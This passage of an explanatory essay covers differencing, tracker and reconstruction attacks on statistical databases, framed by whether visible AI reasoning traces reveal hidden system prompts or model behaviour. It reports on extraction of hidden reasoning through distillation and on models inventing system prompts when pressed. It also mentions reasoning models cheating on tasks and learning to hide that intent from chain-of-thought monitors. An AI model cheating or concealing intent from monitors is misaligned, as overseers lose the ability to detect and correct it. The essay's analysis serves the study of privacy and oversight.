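# Differencing and Reconstruction Attacks, and Whether Visible AI Reasoning Exposes Hidden Prompts and Models

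## What is hidden, what is shown, and what the question is

A statistical database is a collection of individual records that answers only questions about groups, such as counts and sums. Census offices, tax authorities and medical researchers rely on such databases because the totals are useful and the individual records are private. Totals can still give a record away. Suppose a firm's payroll system reports totals and nothing else:

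- The twelve people in the sales department earn $900,000 between them.
- The eleven who joined before this year earn $830,000 between them.
- The one new recruit therefore earns $70,000.

Each total covers enough people to look harmless, and the system works as its designers intended. Dwork writes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that encrypting the records in a medical database would not help, because "the privacy compromise arises from correct operation of the database". The person who learns the secret is an ordinary user who is entitled to both answers.

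AI developers seem to be in a similar position. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and lets millions of people ask it questions. The company keeps some things hidden, including the instructions it gives the model and the numbers that make up the model. Many models now write their reasoning step by step before they answer, and some developers show that reasoning to users. The question is whether an outsider who collects enough of this reasoning, over many users and many questions, can work out what the developer has hidden, much as two totals reveal a salary.

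Here too, the people who try are often customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an effort to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models that began by early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model rather than breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. This resembles the payroll case, but it is unclear whether they pieced a secret together from many replies or got the model to disclose it.

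### Terms

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. A token log-probability is the logarithm of one of those probabilities. For example, the natural log-probability is about −0.69 for a token with a 50% chance and about −4.6 for one with a 1% chance. Some services return log-probabilities along with the text, which gives an outsider more detail about the model, since the text shows only which tokens the software picked. But in July 2025, Microsoft listed log-probabilities among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support on Microsoft's cloud service.

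A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message, usually without showing the user. OpenAI and Anthropic write them for their own chat products, and businesses that build applications on their models write their own, which might include rules for handling refunds or subjects to avoid. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) concluded that the ChatGPT and Claude websites have system prompts, while the same companies' models have none when a programmer calls them directly through an application programming interface (API). The models still generated claims to have one and, when pressed, plausible but made-up text for it. A convincing system prompt in a reply is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is real.

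A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher explained in August 2026 that the model writes its reasoning as ordinary text, enclosed in markers, in the same response as the answer. Separate software then uses the markers to send the reasoning and the answer to different places. The raw trace is the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it. A summarised trace is a shorter account of the raw trace, and at Anthropic a second model writes it.

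### What there is to protect

The developer's simplest secret is the text of the system prompt. Anyone who obtains it can read it, publish it or paste it into their own product.

The model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into probabilities for the next token. Large models have billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge or permission. CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, notes that American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes to prevent weight theft (CNAS, 2026).

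A model's behaviour, such as how well it writes code, how it approaches a proof and what it refuses to do, is harder to protect because every customer sees some of it. A competitor can train another model on the replies to give it similar abilities, a practice called distillation. CNAS points out that this bypasses the defences companies have built for their weights, since the competitor doesn't need the weights.

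The law may also treat these secrets differently. Trade secret protection requires reasonable efforts to keep information secret. LawAI, a legal research institute, observes that anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary outputs, which makes it hard to argue that copying from them takes a trade secret. LawAI thinks the argument would be different for token-level probabilities, or for full reasoning chains that the developer does not publish. If so, withholding the raw trace strengthens a developer's legal position as well as making copying harder.

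Whether an attacker has recovered a secret depends on what makes it valuable. Verbatim recovery means obtaining a hidden prompt word for word, while functional recovery means obtaining a prompt or model that behaves like the hidden one, whatever its wording or parameters. An imitation that reproduces only a system prompt's tone of voice does no damage if the secret is a password in the prompt, but if the tone is what makes the prompt valuable, a good imitation is as useful to a competitor as the original. Two models with quite different parameters can give much the same answers, so a successful copy of a model's behaviour is no evidence that anyone has learned its parameters.

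A secret can be recovered by accumulation or by search. In accumulation, each answer gives part of the secret and someone combines the parts, as with the two payroll totals. In search, someone makes many attempts until a single reply discloses the secret. Both can take thousands of queries, so the number of queries doesn't distinguish them. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the attacker would still have the secret after throwing away every reply except the best one. After a successful search they would, but in the payroll case they would have almost nothing, because neither total gives the recruit's salary. Only accumulation works the way a database attack does, so knowing that somebody sent a model 100,000 requests is not enough to tell whether the comparison with databases holds.

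### Who shows what

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the raw reasoning trace from all users of their hosted flagship models, including paying customers, and offer a summary instead.

According to the June 2026 version of *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, customers must request the summary and, for the latest models, may first have to verify their organisation's identity. The API reports exactly how many reasoning tokens the model produced, and OpenAI bills them at the same rate as the answer. The API can also supply an encrypted copy of the trace, which the customer cannot read but can send back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning even when OpenAI has stored nothing.

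Anthropic has a similar arrangement and has tightened it in stages. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, returned its full reasoning. The Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, as of late November 2026, models up to Claude Opus 4.6 still send a summary by default, with more detail in the first few lines. Opus 4.7 and later models send an empty field unless the customer asks for the summary. No setting returns the raw trace. For several recent models, Anthropic warns that the API may refuse a request that tries to get the internal reasoning written into the answer.

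Google likewise lets programmers switch on "thought summaries" for its Gemini models, which it describes as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek, by contrast, returns its V4 Pro model's chain of thought through its API, in a separate field from the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. In a 2025 guide to its earlier reasoning model, DeepSeek told users that they could "view, display, and distill" the reasoning, effectively inviting them to do what American developers try to prevent.

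Much of this difference comes from whether a developer publishes its weights. Anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own machine and read all of its reasoning, as with DeepSeek's open models, the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot, and gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights. A developer that has published its weights has little left to protect by hiding the reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that serve the model to return the raw reasoning unless the customer opts out, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

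Practice can also vary between one company's products. In July 2026 a programmer complained on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, that summaries had disappeared from Codex, the company's coding tool, but were still available through the paid API.

Some developers publish their system prompts. Anthropic began posting the prompts for its Claude chat applications in August 2024, and xAI put those for its Grok chatbot on GitHub in May 2025. Researchers can compare a prompt they believe they have recovered with the published one. Other businesses that write prompts for their own applications decide whether to disclose them.

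### The reasons for hiding and for showing

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) why it would show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full trace. It had considered user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It said the most about monitoring, which it hoped would reveal misconduct, such as a model manipulating its user. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI would not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. Without that training, the trace may contain things the company does not want users to see. OpenAI also decided to teach the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer, and it conceded that hiding the trace "has disadvantages".

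Later work by OpenAI supports one step in this argument. The company found that its reasoning models often stated their intentions openly, even writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, and that a second model could read the trace and flag the cheating. When training penalised such thoughts directly, models could learn to hide the intention and go on cheating. So training a model to produce a tidy trace for the public can make it harder to monitor. But the argument for secrecy also depends on the premise that users must not see untidy reasoning, which DeepSeek's practice shows a developer can reject. Secrecy on these grounds also preserves OpenAI's ability to monitor its models without giving outsiders the same view.

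The policy is the same in late 2026, and OpenAI now enforces it more actively. OpenAI's programming guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the reason that users see only summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, presents unauthorised copying as a separate safety problem. According to a report by the Indian news agency ANI, *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (webindia123, 2026), the concern is that a copy can acquire a model's abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology without its safeguards. OpenAI also found in an internal study that exact traces were generally better training material for cybersecurity tasks than summaries. The commercial motive that the company acknowledged in 2024 remains, and hiding the trace serves both purposes, so the policy alone is not enough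 to tell how much each one matters to OpenAI.

Others in the industry make much the same case. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an association of leading AI companies, calls reasoning traces a prime target for copying because they reflect how a model reaches its answer. Google regards copying Gemini through its outputs as intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. The research paper *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) states that releasing long traces forfeits valuable intellectual property. It also describes the resulting secrecy as a drawback, because the threat of copying gives developers a reason to summarise traces, hide token probabilities and restrict what users can do.

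One argument for showing the reasoning trace is that customers pay for all of it, since OpenAI and Anthropic charge for every reasoning token, including those they do not return. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), an engineer objects that customers need this text to follow what an AI agent is doing during a long task it carries out by itself. O'Shei accepts that the trace is not fully reliable. It is still often the first sign that something is going wrong, and an operator who sees it can stop the agent before it does something destructive, such as deleting files. Seeing the steps that led to an answer also makes it easier for users to check.

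Outside researchers have a similar interest. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If so, an academic or regulator who sees only outputs has the weaker method and must rely on the developer for the stronger one.

How long this advantage will last is uncertain. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models perform without writing out any reasoning and how far they can control what they write in the trace. Better base models and some architecture changes improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers call both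 measures imperfect indicators, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Traces would then be less useful to the public when published and to the developer's own monitors when hidden.

Summaries are the usual compromise. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning while preventing misuse. That may be enough for a customer who wants to follow an argument and check the answer. But a researcher studying the model's behavior may be looking for a single revealing line, and without the raw trace, they can't check whether the summary left it out.

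## Differencing attacks: subtracting one permitted answer from another

Working out a recruit's salary from the two payroll totals is an example of a differencing attack, in which someone learns about one record by comparing answers about two groups that differ only in that record. Computer scientists in the 1970s studied the obvious defence, refusing questions about small groups, and found that it fails for almost any database that gives exact answers.

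### The minimum-size rule

The fullest early analysis is *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979), which examines databases whose users can select any group of records by describing it, for example as "female professors in computer science or mathematics". The records that fit the description are the query set, and the system reports how many there are or the sum of a value in them, such as salary. A compromise occurs when a user deduces from the answers confidential information that they did not already have. It is positive if the user learns a value, for instance that an employee called Baker gave $100 to a political cause, and negative if the user only rules a value out, for instance that Baker gave $200.

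The paper's example is an imaginary university college with twelve employees. Users can ask for counts and totals but never see the table itself.

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary | Political contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | $20,000 | $50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | $15,000 | $100 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 | $200 |
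| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 | $50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | $18,000 | $0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 | $150 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | $10,000 | $20 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | $18,000 | $500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | $3,000 | $10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | $20,000 | $15 |
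| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 | $100 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | $3,000 | $0 |

Suppose a user knows that Dodd is a woman and a computer science professor, and wants to know her salary. If the system answers every query, the user can ask how many female computer science professors there are, and then how many of them earn $15,000. Both answers are one, so Dodd earns $15,000.

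The minimum-size rule blocks this by letting the system answer only if the query set contains at least k records, where the database's managers choose k. Such rules are still in use. Ads Data Hub, Google's service for analysing advertising campaigns, requires about 50 people per row of results in one mode and about 20 in another (*Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub*).

The rule must also bar very large query sets, because a user can find a small group's total by subtracting everyone else's total from the total for the whole database. All twelve employees earn a total of $194,000, and the eleven who are not female computer science professors earn $179,000, so Dodd, the only female computer science professor, earns $15,000. In a database of n records, the system must refuse query sets with more than n − k records as well as those with fewer than k. With twelve employees and k = 2, it answers only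 for groups of 2 to 10. In practice, according to InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases*, systems still give the total for the whole database, since that figure is harmless if users cannot get the total for nearly everyone.

### Trackers

Even with both limits in place, two permitted questions reveal Dodd's salary. The five women in the college earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000 in total. Dodd is the only person in the first group who is not in the second, so she earns the difference, $15,000.

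The method comes from earlier work by Jan Schlörer. The user takes a description C that fits only one person, here "female computer science professor", and splits it into two parts, A ("female") and B ("computer science professor"). Next, the user forms a group T of everyone who fits A but not B. If A and T are both large enough for the system to answer, then

q(C) = q(A) − q(T)

where q stands for any count or total. Schlörer called T a tracker, and Denning and colleagues call it an individual tracker because it serves to track down facts about one person.

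Schlörer's own version used only counts, so the user had to guess a salary and test it. The user could ask how many women either are not computer science professors or earn $25,000. The answer is four, the same as the number of women who are not computer science professors, so Dodd does not earn $25,000. With $15,000 in place of $25,000, the answer rises to five, so Dodd earns $15,000. Another researcher, Palme, showed that salary totals also work and reveal the salary without guessing.

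If A or T has too few members, the user can get around this by adding the same unrelated records to both, which cancel out in the subtraction. A vague description of the target is harder to overcome. Someone who knew only that Dodd was a woman in the computer science department would find two such people, Dodd and the student Irons, and could discover that one of them earns $15,000, but not which.

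### One tracker for the whole database

A user needs a new individual tracker for each person, but Denning and colleagues found that a single description, which they call a general tracker, works for everyone in the database. Any description T that fits at least 2k and at most n − 2k records qualifies. In the college that means 4 to 8 people, so "male", which fits seven, is a general tracker.

The user starts by adding the men's salaries ($104,000) to the women's ($90,000). This gives Q, the total for the whole database, even if the system refuses to state it directly. For any description C that fits too few records,

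q(C) = q(C + T) + q(C + not T) − Q

where the plus sign inside the brackets means "or". To find Dodd's salary, the user asks for the total earned by people who are either male or a female computer science professor. These are the seven men and Dodd, and they earn $119,000. The user then asks the same question with "female" in place of "male". Dodd is already one of the women, so the answer is $90,000. The two groups together contain everyone in the college once and Dodd twice, and subtracting Q leaves her salary:

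$119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000

The limits of 2k and n − 2k ensure that the system will answer both questions. Fewer than k records match C, so adding them to a group of at most n − 2k records cannot take the group above n − k. The same holds for "not T", which also matches between 2k and n − 2k records. For the next target, the user reuses T and Q and asks two more questions. A similar formula recovers totals for groups that are too large to query directly, such as the eleven employees who are male or professors.

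A general tracker must match at least 2k and at most n − 2k records, so one can exist only if k is no more than a quarter of n. Call a set of records that share the same listed characteristics a class. When k is that small and there are at least 2k + 1 classes, some combination of classes always has the right size to be a tracker. With fewer classes, a tracker may or may not exist. For example, with eight records and k = 2, a tracker must match exactly four records. If the records form two classes of four, either class is a tracker. If they form classes of 1, 1, 1 and 5, no combination adds up to four, so there is no tracker.

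Real databases usually have far more variety than this. In one medical database, Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. He also calculated that if every value of a characteristic is equally common, more than 99% of the possible query sets are often trackers, so a user could find one by guessing. The values of real characteristics are less evenly spread, and Denning and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had definitively studied real databases. Still, *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) treats it as established that a tracker is easy to build for any group of records.

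Raising k does not solve the problem. With k = 4, the system answers only for groups of 4 to 8 employees, and the college has no general tracker. But the system still reports that the four mathematicians gave $900 in political contributions and that they and Dodd together gave $950, so Dodd gave $50. Denning and colleagues use this case to illustrate a double tracker, a pair of descriptions in which everyone who fits the first also fits the second. Their full formula has two more terms, which cancel here. Double trackers can exist until k exceeds a third of n, at which point the system refuses about two-thirds of all group sizes. Even beyond that point, individual trackers usually exist.

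A high limit mainly harms ordinary users, who lose the statistics for every group outside the permitted range. Someone with a tracker can still calculate the missing figures. Variety among the records makes a database more interesting to researchers, but it also makes a tracker more likely. The paper therefore concludes that strict size limits can ruin a database's usefulness without making it secure. A database cannot guarantee complete secrecy for individual records while giving exact statistics for any group a user describes.

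### Restricting overlap

All these subtractions rely on groups that share most of their members. For example, the group of five women includes all four women who are not computer science professors. A system could instead limit how many records two query sets may share.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much this helps. In their model, every query asks for the total of exactly g records, no two queries may share more than r records, and the user already knows p of the values. To learn one more value, the user needs at least

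1 + (g − (p + 1)) / r

queries. The reason is that the user must cancel every other unknown value in the total. The first query covers g records. One of them is the target and the user may already know p others, which leaves g − (p + 1) records, and each of these must turn up in another query before it can cancel. A later query can repeat at most r of them.

With groups of 100, a user who knows nothing in advance needs at least 100 queries if two groups can share at most one record, and at least three if they can share up to 50. Under the one-record limit, the paper gives a method that needs 2g − 1 queries, or 199 for groups of 100, as long as the database has at least 9,901 records. If it has fewer than 5,050, no series of permitted queries can succeed. A limit on overlap therefore offers very little protection unless it is tight, and a tight limit protects best in a small database.

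Totals for equal-sized groups can reveal individual records even when subtracting one total from another can't isolate a person. Dobkin and colleagues describe a database of nine political donors. Users can get the total donated by any three who share an industry, a political leaning, a region or a level of favour with the administration. The twelve totals together determine how much each donor gave.

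Someone with outside knowledge needs even less. The three sugar-industry donors gave a total of $120,000, the three north-eastern donors gave a total of $90,000, and two people belong to both groups. A user who knows that the remaining north-eastern donor gave $60,000 can work out that the remaining sugar donor gave $30,000 more, or $90,000. A system that checks only its own past answers cannot account for such knowledge.

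Overlap limits are also hard to enforce. The system must keep an up-to-date history for each user, and users who cooperate can divide the queries between them so that no single history looks suspicious. InformIT notes that the rule also hinders ordinary research, because a hospital could not release figures both for all its patients and for those who had a particular treatment.

Google's advertising service nevertheless uses something similar. Google's *Difference checks* explains that the software compares new results with the customer's earlier ones and can remove results that cover many of the same people, even when they come from different campaigns.

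A stricter approach is to prevent partial overlap. The managers divide the records into fixed blocks, and the system answers only for whole blocks. Subtraction can then isolate a whole block, but not a person within it. Scotland's census does this with geography. National Records of Scotland's *Disclosure Control* explains that the census has only one set of small output areas because, with two overlapping sets, people could subtract one area's figures from another's and get statistics for places below the minimum size. However, researchers cannot get exact figures for a group that cuts across the blocks.

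### Refusing dangerous queries

A more flexible approach, called query auditing, is to check each new query against the queries already answered and refuse it only if the combined answers would reveal a record. In Dwork's example, users of a medical database ask how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. An auditor could answer the first question and refuse the second.

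The checking is harder than it looks, partly because what a set of answers reveals depends on the values that the data can take. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a university lecture, gives an example with four unknown numbers and three answers:

- x + y + w = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + z = 1

If the numbers can be anything, these equations have many solutions and the user cannot be sure of any value. Suppose instead that each number is 0 or 1, perhaps because it records whether a patient has a disease. The last two equations mean that x and y are equal. They cannot both be 1, because the first total would then be at least 2. So x and y are 0, which makes w and z 1, and the user knows all four. An auditor has to look for every such coincidence after every query, which Dwork regards as computationally infeasible.

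Refusals cause another problem, which Shmatikov illustrates with an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Suppose a database holds three numbers, and the auditor refuses a query only when the true answer would let the user work out one of them. The user asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses.

If the largest number were above 5, say 9, the user could not tell which of the three it was, so the auditor would have answered. The auditor would refuse only if the largest number were exactly 5, in which case all three must be 5. The user can therefore combine the refusal with what they already knew to work out the whole database.

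A refusal can also reveal private values when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would reveal one of them to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second therefore cannot be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

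Kenthapadi (2006) found that earlier researchers had overlooked this problem, and that an attacker could use some of their auditors to compromise a large fraction of the people in the data. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) had introduced the remedy, which is to decide whether to answer without looking at the hidden values. A simulatable auditor uses only the new query and the earlier queries and answers, all of which the user already has. It refuses if a truthful reply would be dangerous for any data consistent with those answers. The user could run the same check and predict the refusal, so they learn nothing new from it.

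In the example with three numbers, a simulatable auditor that has given the sum will always refuse to give the largest number. This prevents the leak, but many of the refusals are unnecessary. If the numbers were 1, 5 and 9, for instance, the auditor could safely have answered. Researchers have since extended the work to other kinds of question, and *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a method for databases that answer a mixture of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations.

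Users who cooperate are a problem even for a simulatable auditor. If it keeps a separate history for each user, two users can ask one question each and subtract one answer from the other. If it combines everyone's history, one user's questions can cause it to refuse questions that another user needs answered.

### What differencing requires

Differencing depends on exact answers. When someone subtracts one total from another, the shared records cancel but random errors do not. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used the cell key method to make small random changes to the counts it published from the 2021 census in England and Wales, and it lists differencing among the risks it guards against. The UK Statistics Authority's *EAP215 Statistical Disclosure Control and Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that the difference between two such counts is the true difference plus two sets of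 noise, so a difference of one may not reflect a real person. According to Google's *Noise injection*, the company's advertising service does not run difference checks, which look for overlap between results, when it adds noise. However, noise that defeats a single subtraction may not be enough when someone combines many answers.

The attacker must also know who is in each group. The college's answers show that exactly one female computer science professor works there and that she earns $15,000, but the attacker has to know from elsewhere that she is Dodd. If the groups differ by two people, the subtraction gives only their combined salary.

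Finally, the records that the two groups share must stay the same between the queries. Denning and colleagues assume that nobody updates or deletes a record during the attack. Suppose the user asks for the women's total, Flynn then gets a $2,000 raise, and the user asks for the same total without computer science professors. The subtraction would put Dodd's salary at $13,000, which is $2,000 too low, and the user couldn't detect the error from the two answers.

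A change to the data can help an attacker who knows about it. When one person joins a department, the attacker can find the newcomer's salary by asking for the department's total before and after and subtracting. For this reason, InformIT's rules for databases divided into blocks require managers to add and remove records in pairs. Giving less detailed answers reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) describes a system that reveals only whether a count has reached a threshold. Someone who asks before and after a change can still learn whether it moved the count across the threshold. The paper accepts this as unavoidable when a system gives exact answers about changing data.

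## Reconstruction attacks: solving many inexact answers together

A differencing attack needs nearly exact answers and two groups that differ by one person, but a reconstruction attack can work without either. The attacker treats each published figure as a condition that the hidden records must meet, then looks for a set of records that meets all the conditions.

*Reconstruction Attacks* (Wu, 2021), a set of lecture notes, gives a small example modelled on census tables. A table reports that three men live in an area, with a median age of 30 and a mean age of 44. If ages run from 1 to 125, there are more than 330,000 possible combinations of three ages. The median means that the second-oldest man is 30. The mean makes the three ages add up to 132, so the youngest and the oldest add up to 102. The youngest is at most 30, which leaves 30 combinations. If the table also reports that two of the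 men are Black and that their mean age is 28, their ages add up to 56, so the third man is 76 and the other two are 26 and 30.

### Four wrong answers

Those figures are exact. A system can make its answers less revealing by adding random errors, but the same kind of reasoning can still work. Suppose a clinic's database records whether each of four patients has a certain disease, and users know that the system changes each count by at most one.

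| Group | Reported number with the disease | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cara | 3 | At least two have it |
| Ann, Ben, Dan | 3 | At least two have it |
| Ann, Cara, Dan | 0 | At most one has it |
| Ben, Cara, Dan | 0 | At most one has it |

If Ann did not have the disease, Ben and Cara would both need to have it to make two in the top row. The bottom row allows only one of them to have it, so Ann must have the disease. If Ben did not have it, Ann and Cara would both need to, but the third row allows only one of them, so Ben has it too. Since the third row allows only one patient and Ann has the disease, Cara and Dan do not. The user now knows all four diagnoses, although every answer was wrong. The true counts were 2, 2, 1 and 1.

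The errors in this example happen to help the user. If the system had reported the true counts, several combinations of diagnoses would have fit them, because the user would still have had to allow for an error of one.

### Why any fitting candidate is nearly right

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved a result that does not depend on luck. In their model, a database holds n records, each with one secret bit (0 or 1). A query selects a group of records, and the true answer is the number of 1s in the group. The system reports a count within αn of the true answer, where α is a fraction. With 10,000 records and α = 0.01, every reported count is within 100 of the true one.

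In practice, the user selects groups by facts they already know, such as age and postcode, and the secret bit is what they want to learn, such as a diagnosis. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the user does not need to be able to ask about anyone by name.

Suppose the user asks about every possible group. The user then picks a candidate, which is a list of n zeros and ones, whose own count for each group is within αn of the reported answer. Any candidate that passes this test is nearly right, for the following reasons:

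1. At least one candidate passes, because the true bits do.
2. For any group, the true count and the candidate's count are both within αn of the reported answer. They therefore differ from each other by at most 2αn.
3. Take the group of people whose true bit is 1 and whose bit in the candidate is 0. The true count for this group is its full size, and the candidate's count is zero. By step 2, the group has at most 2αn members.
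4. Take the group of people whose true bit is 0 and whose bit in the candidate is 1. Here the true count is zero and the candidate's count is the full size, so this group also has at most 2αn members.
5. These two groups contain all the candidate's mistakes. The candidate is therefore wrong in at most 4αn bits, or a fraction 4α of them.

The user does not know who belongs to the two groups of mistakes. But the user has asked about every group, including these two, so the answers rule out any candidate with too many mistakes.

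With 10,000 records and errors of up to 100, the candidate is wrong for at most 400 people and correct for at least 9,600. Random guessing would be correct for roughly 5,000. Even with errors of up to 500, or 5% of the database, the candidate is correct for at least 8,000.

According to Dwork and Yekhanin's *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, the result disappointed many statisticians. The statisticians had hoped to clean a database once and then let anyone get accurate answers to questions that nobody had specified in advance. But a cleaned database that gives accurate answers about every group also reveals nearly every record.

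### Asking fewer questions

Nobody could carry out this attack on a database of 10,000 records, because it takes 2^10,000 questions, a number with 3,011 digits. Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that takes far fewer questions but needs more accurate answers.

In this version, the user asks about random groups, each containing about half the records. Testing every candidate would still take too long, so the user lets each secret bit be any number from 0 to 1, such as 0.3. This turns the search into a linear program, a problem of finding numbers that satisfy many linear conditions. Computers can solve such problems quickly. The user then rounds each number to 0 or 1.

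Dinur and Nissim's attack used on the order of n log² n questions. Dwork and Yekhanin cut this to n by choosing the groups according to a fixed mathematical pattern, and also made the calculation much faster. Both attacks require the errors to be well below √n, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 entries.

*Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, gives a version of the pattern-based attack that gets at most 16E² bits wrong if every answer is within E of the true count. With 10,000 records and errors of up to 5 people, that is 16 × 25 = 400 mistakes, the same as in the earlier example. This attack needs a few tens of thousands of questions, while the earlier one tolerated errors of 100 people but needed an impossible number of questions. The guarantee weakens quickly as the errors grow, and at E = 25 it allows 10,000 mistakes, one for every person in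 the database.

The square root comes from the way mistakes cancel. Suppose a candidate is wrong about m people. A random group contains about half of them. Some of these mistakes make the candidate's count too high and others make it too low, so they partly cancel, and the count is typically off by about √m/2 or more. A question rules out the candidate if this gap is larger than 2E, the most that errors in the answers can account for. Candidates that remain after many such questions can therefore be wrong about at most a fixed multiple of E² people. If E is well below √n, then E² is well below n, and the remaining candidates are right about most people.

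Asking many random questions makes it very unlikely that a bad candidate goes undetected. In Wu's version of the proof, each random question has at least a one in ten chance of exposing any particular bad candidate, so the chance that 20n questions all miss it is at most 0.9^(20n), which is less than 1 in 2^(2n). There are only 2^n candidates, so the chance that any bad one goes undetected is less than 1 in 2^n.

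No attack can do much better than this with so few questions. Suppose the system picks half the records at random, answers every question from those alone and doubles the counts. With n records, its answers are typically off by up to about √n, or 100 for 10,000 records. An attacker can only guess about the people left out, so reconstruction fails. But the people in the sample may lose all their privacy. Dwork and colleagues therefore consider resistance to reconstruction too weak a standard.

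In a more modest attack, called tracing, the attacker already has someone's data and wants to know whether that person is in the database. In 2008, researchers showed that they could use the published averages from a genetic study to tell whether a person whose DNA they had was a participant. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance when everyone in the study has the same disease. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by changing the rules on access to such statistics.

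A few very inaccurate answers do not prevent reconstruction either. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an efficient attack works if at least three-quarters of the answers have small errors, and a slow one works if 51% do. The kind of question matters more. Counts of people who share several characteristics, such as eye colour, hair colour and month of birth, can be varied enough for reconstruction. For simpler sets of questions, such as how many people fall into each of several separate categories, a system can protect everyone with errors much smaller than √n.

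### A test on a commercial system

The startup Aircloak developed Diffix, a system that sits between analysts and a confidential database and adds noise to the answers. From December 2017 to May 2018, the company offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. It gave researchers access to five datasets through Diffix, explained how the system worked, and supplied full copies of the data so they could check their results.

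Diffix already had defences against the obvious attacks. If a system draws new noise for every answer, a user can repeat a question and average the noise away. Diffix therefore ties part of the noise to the records a question covers, so rewording the question does not change that part. Diffix also adds noise for each condition in a question. Listing the members of a random group takes many conditions, which raises the noise to about √n and should defeat reconstruction.

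Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, got around this by using arithmetic on clients' identification numbers to describe groups that were random enough. Each question then needed only a few conditions, which kept the noise small. They tested the attack on a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank, where they knew the clients' numbers and tried to find out which loans had a particular status.

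They attacked four ranges of client numbers separately, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans, and used 3,500 questions for each. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, so most answers were within 4 of the true count. They used a linear program to find the values that minimized the total error across all the answers, and this gave the correct value for all 455 loans.

For these groups, √n ranged from about 8.5 to 12, and the noise was not far below it. The attack therefore did better than the proofs guarantee, helped by the large number of questions. Cohen and Nissim tested the effect of adding questions in simulations with 100 records and the same amount of noise. Average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 questions and 99% at 2,050. With 2,550 questions, it fell below 95% once the noise's standard deviation reached 7. Every calculation took less than four seconds on a laptop.

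The attack on Diffix relied on knowing which client numbers were in the database. In another simulation, Cohen and Nissim tried to recover those numbers. Of 100 possible numbers, 12 were in use, and the program found 11 without wrongly including any others.

Aircloak responded by banning arithmetic on columns that identify individuals. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes how a second team, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman, defeated the revised system in the company's 2020 contest. The team combined columns of taxi ride data that did not identify anyone on their own, and inferred passengers' payment methods with more than 95% accuracy. Aircloak then restricted the permitted questions again. Its two changes blocked both known attacks, but neither limited how much a user could learn by combining many answers.

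### A test on the US census

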